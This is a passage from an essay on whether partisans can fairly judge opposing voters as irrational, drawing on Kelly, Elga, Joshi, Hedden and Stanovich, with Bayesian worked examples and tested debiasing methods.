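The two grounds support different conclusions. If there is no fact about which of two worldviews is better, nobody can truly say that a voter was irrational to prefer one of them, and an unbiased judge would do no better than a biased one. But this applies only to judgements about aims. Ray wanted to keep his trailer plant open. If he dismissed good figures showing that a tariff would probably close it, anyone can describe his mistake without ranking his aims against their own. Bias makes judgements of every kind unreliable, but an unreliable judgement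 can still be true.

### What a biased judge's word is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Neil formed his opinion of a tax plan irrationally. Gwen, who supports the other party, has talked to Neil and says he did. She calls 90% of irrational opponents irrational, but also 70% of rational ones.

The chance that Neil is irrational and Gwen says so is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The chance that he is rational and she calls him irrational is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. Her verdict should therefore raise the observer's estimate from 50% to only 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or 56%. The same verdict from a judge who also identifies 90% of the irrational voters, but wrongly calls only 10% of the others irrational, would raise it to 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%.

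The table adds Hugh, who belongs to Neil's party and seldom finds fault with its supporters.

| Judge | Says "irrational" when it is true | Says "irrational" when it is false | Chance that Neil is irrational if the judge says so | Chance that Neil is irrational if the judge says he isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen, an opponent | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Hugh, an ally | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
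| A careful judge | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Partisans' judgements are most informative when they go against their own side. The observer learns very little from Gwen's accusation, but if she clears Neil, the estimate falls by half. Hugh's accusation is stronger evidence than hers because he makes so few.

The rates are invented, and measuring them for real partisans would be hard because researchers would first have to know which voters are irrational.

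Suppose Gwen calls Neil, who votes for the opposing party, irrational. Even if an observer learns that Gwen is biased, her accusation should slightly raise the observer's estimate of the probability that Neil is irrational, as long as she is more likely to accuse an irrational voter than a rational one. The observer should not conclude from her bias that Neil is rational.

### Kelly on disagreement and bias

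Gwen might hope to improve her verdicts by first making sure that she is unbiased herself. But on the account of the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), Neil would still look biased to her. In outline, the argument is:

1. To be biased is to depart from a genuine norm, such as believing what is true or treating like cases alike, and to do so systematically, not at random.
2. Someone who holds an opinion thinks that it is true, so she must think that people with the opposite opinion have departed from the truth.
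3. If they differ from her on many points and always in the same direction, their errors will look systematic to her.
4. She must therefore think that they are biased, even if she knows nothing about how they reached their opinions.

Suppose Maria and Paul each estimate how far extra police reduced crime in six cities, and Paul's estimate is lower every time. If Maria's figures are right, Paul has made six errors in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, all six would fall on the same side only 1 time in 32, so Maria concludes that something is pulling his estimates down. Paul starts from his own figures and concludes by the same reasoning that something is pushing hers up. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) notes that this can happen even when two people are equally rational and have the same evidence.

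Kelly's account explains why people accused of bias so often reply "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!", an example from his paper *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*. It also makes the accusation weaker evidence of bias. If Gwen thinks opponents are biased whenever they disagree with her, she will call them biased whether or not they are, so her verdict will leave an observer who was 50% confident that they are biased at 50%.

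A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects to the first step. The reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always calls a foul on the attacker when a defender slides into his path, although under the rules the foul is the defender's. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams. His errors are systematic, so he is biased on Kelly's account, but most people would call him incompetent. Kelly replies to similar examples that he wants to capture what is important in the idea of bias, even if the result differs from ordinary usage "at the margins".

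The objection matters for judging voters because people who call their opponents biased mean that those opponents favour their own side. If Paul's newspaper prints crime figures that are too high, he will consistently overestimate crime without favouring any side. Maria can reasonably infer that something is distorting his estimates, but she would have to check his sources to find out whether the fault is his.

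In the summary of his lecture *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly says that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their own thinking is working perfectly, and that rationality sometimes requires bias. So even a partisan who accepts his whole argument can't conclude that opponents are irrational just because they are biased.

In the remaining case, Maria is unbiased and Paul is not, but neither can prove it. Kelly thinks Maria is generally in a stronger position to keep her opinion. He made a related point in a 2010 paper on disagreement, arguing that when two people discover they disagree, the original evidence still counts, so whoever weighed it correctly keeps some advantage.

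The reviewer answers with the example of a man called Truenorth, who was born with a reliable sense of direction but has no evidence that he has it. Someone blindfolds him, spins him round and asks him to point north. He points the right way in all ten trials, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks Truenorth is no more rational in trusting his answers than someone who guessed would be.

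Whoever is right about Truenorth, his friends at the party cannot tell from his confidence that he is pointing north, so they need a compass. Similarly, even if Maria's fairness entitles her to her opinion, an observer listening to her and Paul cannot see her fairness.

### Elga on discounting people who are wrong about other things

Gwen may say that she distrusts Neil's opinion because he is wrong about so much else, and that this is a better reason than their disagreement about the tax plan. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, examines this kind of reasoning in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

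He begins with a simpler disagreement. You and a friend watch a horse race, and you think she is as good as you at judging finishes. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that you should now think it 50% likely that you are right. If you were instead 70% sure each time this happened, then after a hundred such disagreements you would think that you had been right about 70 times and she only 30, and would conclude that you were the better judge. But nobody has told you who won any of the races, so you have no evidence of that.

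This seems to imply that people should give up their opinions on almost every political question, since everyone knows thoughtful people who disagree. Elga thinks that it does not, and explains why with two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion:

1. How far Ann should defer to Beth depends on how likely she thinks Beth is to be right when they disagree, setting aside her own reasoning about the disputed question.
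2. If they disagreed about a multiplication, Ann could judge this from Beth's training and past results.
3. Abortion is different because it is connected to other questions they have discussed, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants.
4. Ann thinks that Beth is wrong about most of those too.
5. Even setting abortion aside, Ann therefore expects Beth to get it wrong, and need not treat her opinion as equal to her own.

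One objection is that Ann has only assumed that she is right about the connected questions, and that she ought to treat the whole group as one large disagreement and ask how likely Beth is to be right about that. Elga replies that this question would have no answer. He points out that you can say what you would think of the singer Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not if you ignored the fact that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on that fact. Likewise, if Ann set aside all her views on souls, rights and infants, she would have no opinion left about how good Beth is at ethics.

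The reply shows that Elga's principle does not require Ann to give up her opinion. But the principle doesn't require her to keep it either, since it has no result for a case like this. Beth can also use the same five steps to discount Ann. The method may describe what is reasonable for each of them, but because it allows both to dismiss each other, an onlooker can't use it to find out who is right.

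Levy, in the review that The Wright Initiative reprinted, adds that the opinions of less reliable people still count. He imagines adding up a column of numbers and getting 945, then learning that 28 schoolchildren have each independently got 944. He should doubt his answer even if he is much better at arithmetic than any of them.

A single dissenter can also give a partisan reason to be less confident. Suppose Ann thinks that she gets 80% of yes-or-no moral questions right and Beth gets 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either Ann is right and Beth wrong (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), so Ann's confidence should fall from 80% to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 73%. Elga thinks that an opponent's disagreement can make someone more confident, but Beth's could do so only if Ann thought that Beth did worse than a coin toss. If Ann thought that Beth was right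 only 40% of the time, her confidence should rise to 86%.

Elga notes that people may think a friend who disagrees with them is thoughtful, well informed and quick-witted, and still not count that friend as an equal on the disputed question. Ann can therefore think Beth is probably wrong about abortion without thinking she reasons badly. Partisans often overlook this possibility when they blame every mistake on a defect in the person who made it.

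### Joshi on being right about everything

Someone could plausibly do worse than a coin toss on a group of connected questions, because one basic mistake can make all the answers wrong. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), asks whether the same is plausible for unconnected questions.

Joshi lists nine political claims, including that abortion is usually wrong, that the minimum wage should go up and that the police unfairly target African Americans. Agreeing with one does not seem to commit anyone to a view on the others. Yet in a survey of 406 Americans, people's answers went together. For example, the correlation between supporting a higher minimum wage and thinking the police unfair was 0.44, about as strong as the link between height and weight among male students. From this he argues:

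1. On many unconnected questions, Americans divide into two groups that give opposite answers.
2. If one group is right on all of them, the other is wrong on all of them.
3. People who merely knew nothing would be right about half the time, so the second group would have to be reliably drawn to falsehood.
4. It is hard to think of a realistic way of forming beliefs that would lead people to the wrong answer on wages, guns, policing and the climate alike.
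5. It is therefore more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that members of both hold some of their opinions for reasons that have little to do with truth.

Someone guessing the answers to nine yes-or-no questions would get all nine wrong only 1 time in 512. By contrast, an engineer who uses the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong because each depends on that figure.

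Joshi considers several ways a partisan might explain the other side's errors. Lower intelligence would make people's answers scattered, not consistently wrong, and neither side has a clear advantage in intelligence. Distrust of experts might explain the errors, but conservatives often agree with economists more than liberals do. He thinks the most promising explanation comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these three extra concerns lead conservatives to wrong conclusions on many subjects. But a conservative could say that liberals miss moral truths because they lack those concerns, and each would have to defend their own list of moral concerns.

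Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, disputes the third step. Liberals and conservatives agree about many things, such as that slavery should be illegal, but these no longer count as political issues. A group could be right about most questions and still be wrong about the few that remain in dispute.

Hedden also shows that a group of like-minded people could have formed because its members are right. Suppose 100,000 people think independently about ten yes-or-no questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any one of them right. About 605 of them will get all ten right (0.6¹⁰ × 100,000), and any other particular set of answers will be less common. About 403 people will be wrong only about one particular question, such as immigration, and about 10 will be wrong about everything. The largest group of independent thinkers who agree on all ten questions will therefore be the one that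 is right about all of them. Other groups can form when people copy a leader who is right about some questions and wrong about others.

If someone finds herself in one of two groups, the chance that she is right about everything rises from 0.6% to about 50%. But her confidence on each question that divides the groups should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless she has other evidence about which group is right. So Hedden defends the partisan against the suspicion that being in a group is a bad sign, but gives her no more reason than Joshi does to think her side is right where it disagrees with the other.

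His model also assumes that people are better than a coin toss on every question. If a misleading press gave 60% of them the wrong idea about trade, the largest group would be right about nine questions and wrong about trade.

Hedden suggests that people could tell which group they are in by introspecting on whether they reached their views independently. Introspection is poor evidence of this, given the bias blind spot. His other suggestion, to go back to the evidence on each question, is better. Gwen will learn more about whether Neil is wrong by studying the tax plan than by reflecting on how independently she thinks.

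Neither philosopher shows that people who take their opinions from a party are irrational. In Hedden's simplest model, people who copy a leader are right just as often as people who think for themselves. Levy argues that on a subject he knows little about, he does better to adopt his party's view than to have no view, even though he is sure that the party is wrong about something. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly argues that people may trust members of their own party more because they infer that those members are more likely to be right.

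### Whether Stanovich's own verdicts survive his argument

Stanovich's essay warns against judging people's political thinking, but he does so several times in it. He says the media are right to criticise conservatives who deny climate science or evolution, and that people who call the other side's worldview irrational are "showing an extreme form of irrationality themselves".

His verdict on climate denial holds, because it concerns a matter of fact that can be judged without ranking anyone's goals, and researchers with many different political opinions have checked the evidence. But then some political questions have objectively right answers, so his claim that politics is the wrong place to look for them is too broad. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that many contentious issues, and by implication not all, depend on values instead of facts. His verdict is also about the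 belief itself, but whether a particular person is irrational to hold it depends on what that person has read and whom they have reason to trust.

Stanovich's verdict on people who judge their opponents is less convincing. If bias makes Gwen unfit to judge Neil, it also makes Stanovich unfit to judge Gwen, since he has political opinions too. Levy says the last and most political chapter of Stanovich's 2021 book contains exactly the errors that come from gathering evidence to suit one's prior beliefs.

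Stanovich also claims that it is irrational to think one can evaluate the rationality of someone else's expressive act. But a person who said in November 2016 that Trump's voters were irrational may have been expressing her values, just as a voter does. If so, Stanovich's claim implies that he cannot call her statement irrational.

Neil could reply that Gwen sincerely believed it and that her belief went far beyond her evidence. That would be a fair criticism, and his argument allows it because the criticism is about beliefs and evidence, not goals. But Gwen could then make the same kind of criticism of Neil.

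A narrower version of his verdict is correct. A Democrat who would overlook Al Sharpton's character but not Trump's is inconsistent on one question, but that is much less serious than extreme irrationality.

### One belief, one voter and a whole electorate

Stanovich's judgement of climate denial is sound partly because it concerns a single belief. Judging a voter's rationality is harder, and judging an electorate's is even harder.

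To judge whether Neil's belief about the tax plan is rational, Gwen needs to know what he believes, what evidence he has seen and how he responded to it. She could find this out in an afternoon. To call Neil himself irrational, she would have to know how he reasons about other things. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that he does not think there is a general trait of rationality, comparable to general intelligence, behind the 20 components his test measures. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers define by adding up events such as a divorce, a job loss or a death in the family. Losing a job adds to a person's stress, but it doesn't make them more likely to have lost a parent. Similarly, Neil may ignore evidence about taxes and still judge probabilities very well.

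A biased judge can badly misjudge what proportion of an electorate is irrational, even if she considers every voter separately. Suppose that 20 in every 100 supporters of each party hold their views on taxes irrationally. If Gwen judges 100 opponents at the rates in the table, she correctly accuses 18 of the 20 irrational ones and wrongly accuses 56 of the other 80, or 74 in all. If she is as lenient with her own side as Hugh is with his, she accuses 6 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, or 14 in all. She will sincerely report that the other party's voters are about five times as likely to be irrational, although the rate is the same in both parties.

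A real difference between the parties would also be weak evidence about any one voter's rationality. If 30% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's were irrational about taxes, most people in both would be rational about them, and Gwen would still have to talk to Neil to find out whether he was.

People have little reason to judge their opponents carefully, because being wrong about millions of strangers has almost no consequences for them. This is an inference from the arguments of Downs and Caplan, not an experimental result. If Gwen runs a bakery and turns Neil down for a job because she wrongly thinks he can't reason, she loses a good baker. But if she is wrong about the 63 million people who voted for Trump in 2016, she loses nothing she would notice. Her verdict might affect her vote, but her vote will almost certainly not decide an election. Judging these voters irrational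 may also please her friends, and it saves her from answering her opponents' arguments.

Some people do suffer from such mistakes. A campaign manager who writes off a county because she thinks its voters are beyond reason may lose an election she could have won. She is therefore likely to judge those voters more carefully than Gwen does, although she needs to know only what would persuade them, not whether it should.

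### Checks that a partisan judge can use

Ballantyne argues in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that once we know how people judge bias, it will often be unreasonable to dismiss opponents as biased, and that we need principled methods for assessing bias in others and in ourselves. Psychologists and political scientists have tested several methods that a judge like Gwen could use, though mostly on other kinds of judgement.

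The simplest approach is a warning. The political scientist Diogo Ferrari describes an experiment that tested one in University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?* He asked 798 American adults about eight policies, from health care and the minimum wage to obscure administrative reforms. Some participants learned which party supported each policy and others did not. Some also read a short message explaining that relying on endorsements can mislead, because parties sometimes support policies that their own voters would reject after more thought. Lewis (2025) notes in *Changing Parties*, a round-up of new research, that this was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before seeing any results, which makes it harder for a researcher to highlight only the findings that worked out.

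Without the warning, participants followed their parties, and on some of the less familiar policies the party labels reversed which side mostly supported them. The warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans by 13.8 percentage points. The equivalent reduction for Democrats was 6 points, with weaker statistical support. In some other conditions the warning made no significant difference. People who read it became less confident that they could tell what a policy contained from the party behind it.

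These are useful effects for a few sentences of text. But Ferrari measured opinions of policies, not of opposing voters, and the warning may work less well on a judgement that people enjoy making. Reducing the effect of party labels is also not always an improvement, since a party's endorsement can be good evidence for someone who knows little about a policy.

Imagining the parties swapped seems to work better than trying to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still favoured the study that agreed with them. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same rating if it had produced the opposite result, and their bias disappeared. Gwen could ask what she would say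 about a member of her own party who had reasoned as Neil did. She would have to keep everything else the same, which is difficult because Neil's party may have given him reasons for trust that hers would not.

Gwen could also read arguments without knowing who made them. Party labels swayed both liberals and conservatives in Cohen's welfare experiments, so removing them may help. A friend could collect explanations that voters from both parties wrote for their choices, remove the names of parties and candidates, and ask her to rate the reasoning. This will often fail on familiar subjects, because she could tell which side an argument against gun control came from without a label.

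Deciding on the standard first prevents a judge from adjusting it to suit the verdict. In Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's hiring study, *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants choosing between a man and a woman for police chief tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones. The favouritism disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning which applicant was which. Gwen could write down, before hearing about any voter, how much evidence a person must ignore to count as irrational and how serious a lie should disqualify a candidate. The standard might still be bad, and if she knows which party it will hurt, she can choose it with that in mind.

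A panel drawn from both sides can offset partisans' errors because they run in opposite directions. If Gwen and Hugh reach their verdicts independently and both call Neil irrational, the chance that he is rises from 50% to 79%. If only Gwen does, their verdicts cancel out and the chance stays at 50%. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found that judges on three-judge panels of a federal appeals court were more likely to follow a legal rule that went against their political preferences when the panel included a judge from the other party, who could expose them if they did not. But a mixed panel cannot correct an error that both sides make. For example, Gwen and Hugh may both have degrees and look down on voters who explain themselves badly.

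Finally, Gwen can make predictions that somebody else scores. Before 20 of her opponents read an independent estimate of the tax plan's cost, she gives each a 90% chance of dismissing it. A common score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Each time she is right she scores 0.01 (0.1²), and each time she is wrong she scores 0.81 (0.9²). If 12 of the 20 dismiss the estimate, her average is 0.33. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Gwen was right about most of these voters but still scored worse because she was far too sure.

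Evidence that such feedback changes how people see opponents is limited but encouraging. Puryear and his colleagues found that learning that one opponent condemned acts such as theft made people more willing to cooperate with the other side. Scoring a single forecast may not be enough, since Graham's $2 bonus for accurate economic predictions barely narrowed the gap between the parties. Even if Gwen scored well, she would have shown only that she can predict what Neil will do with the estimate. She would still have to ask him why he dismissed it before deciding whether that was irrational.
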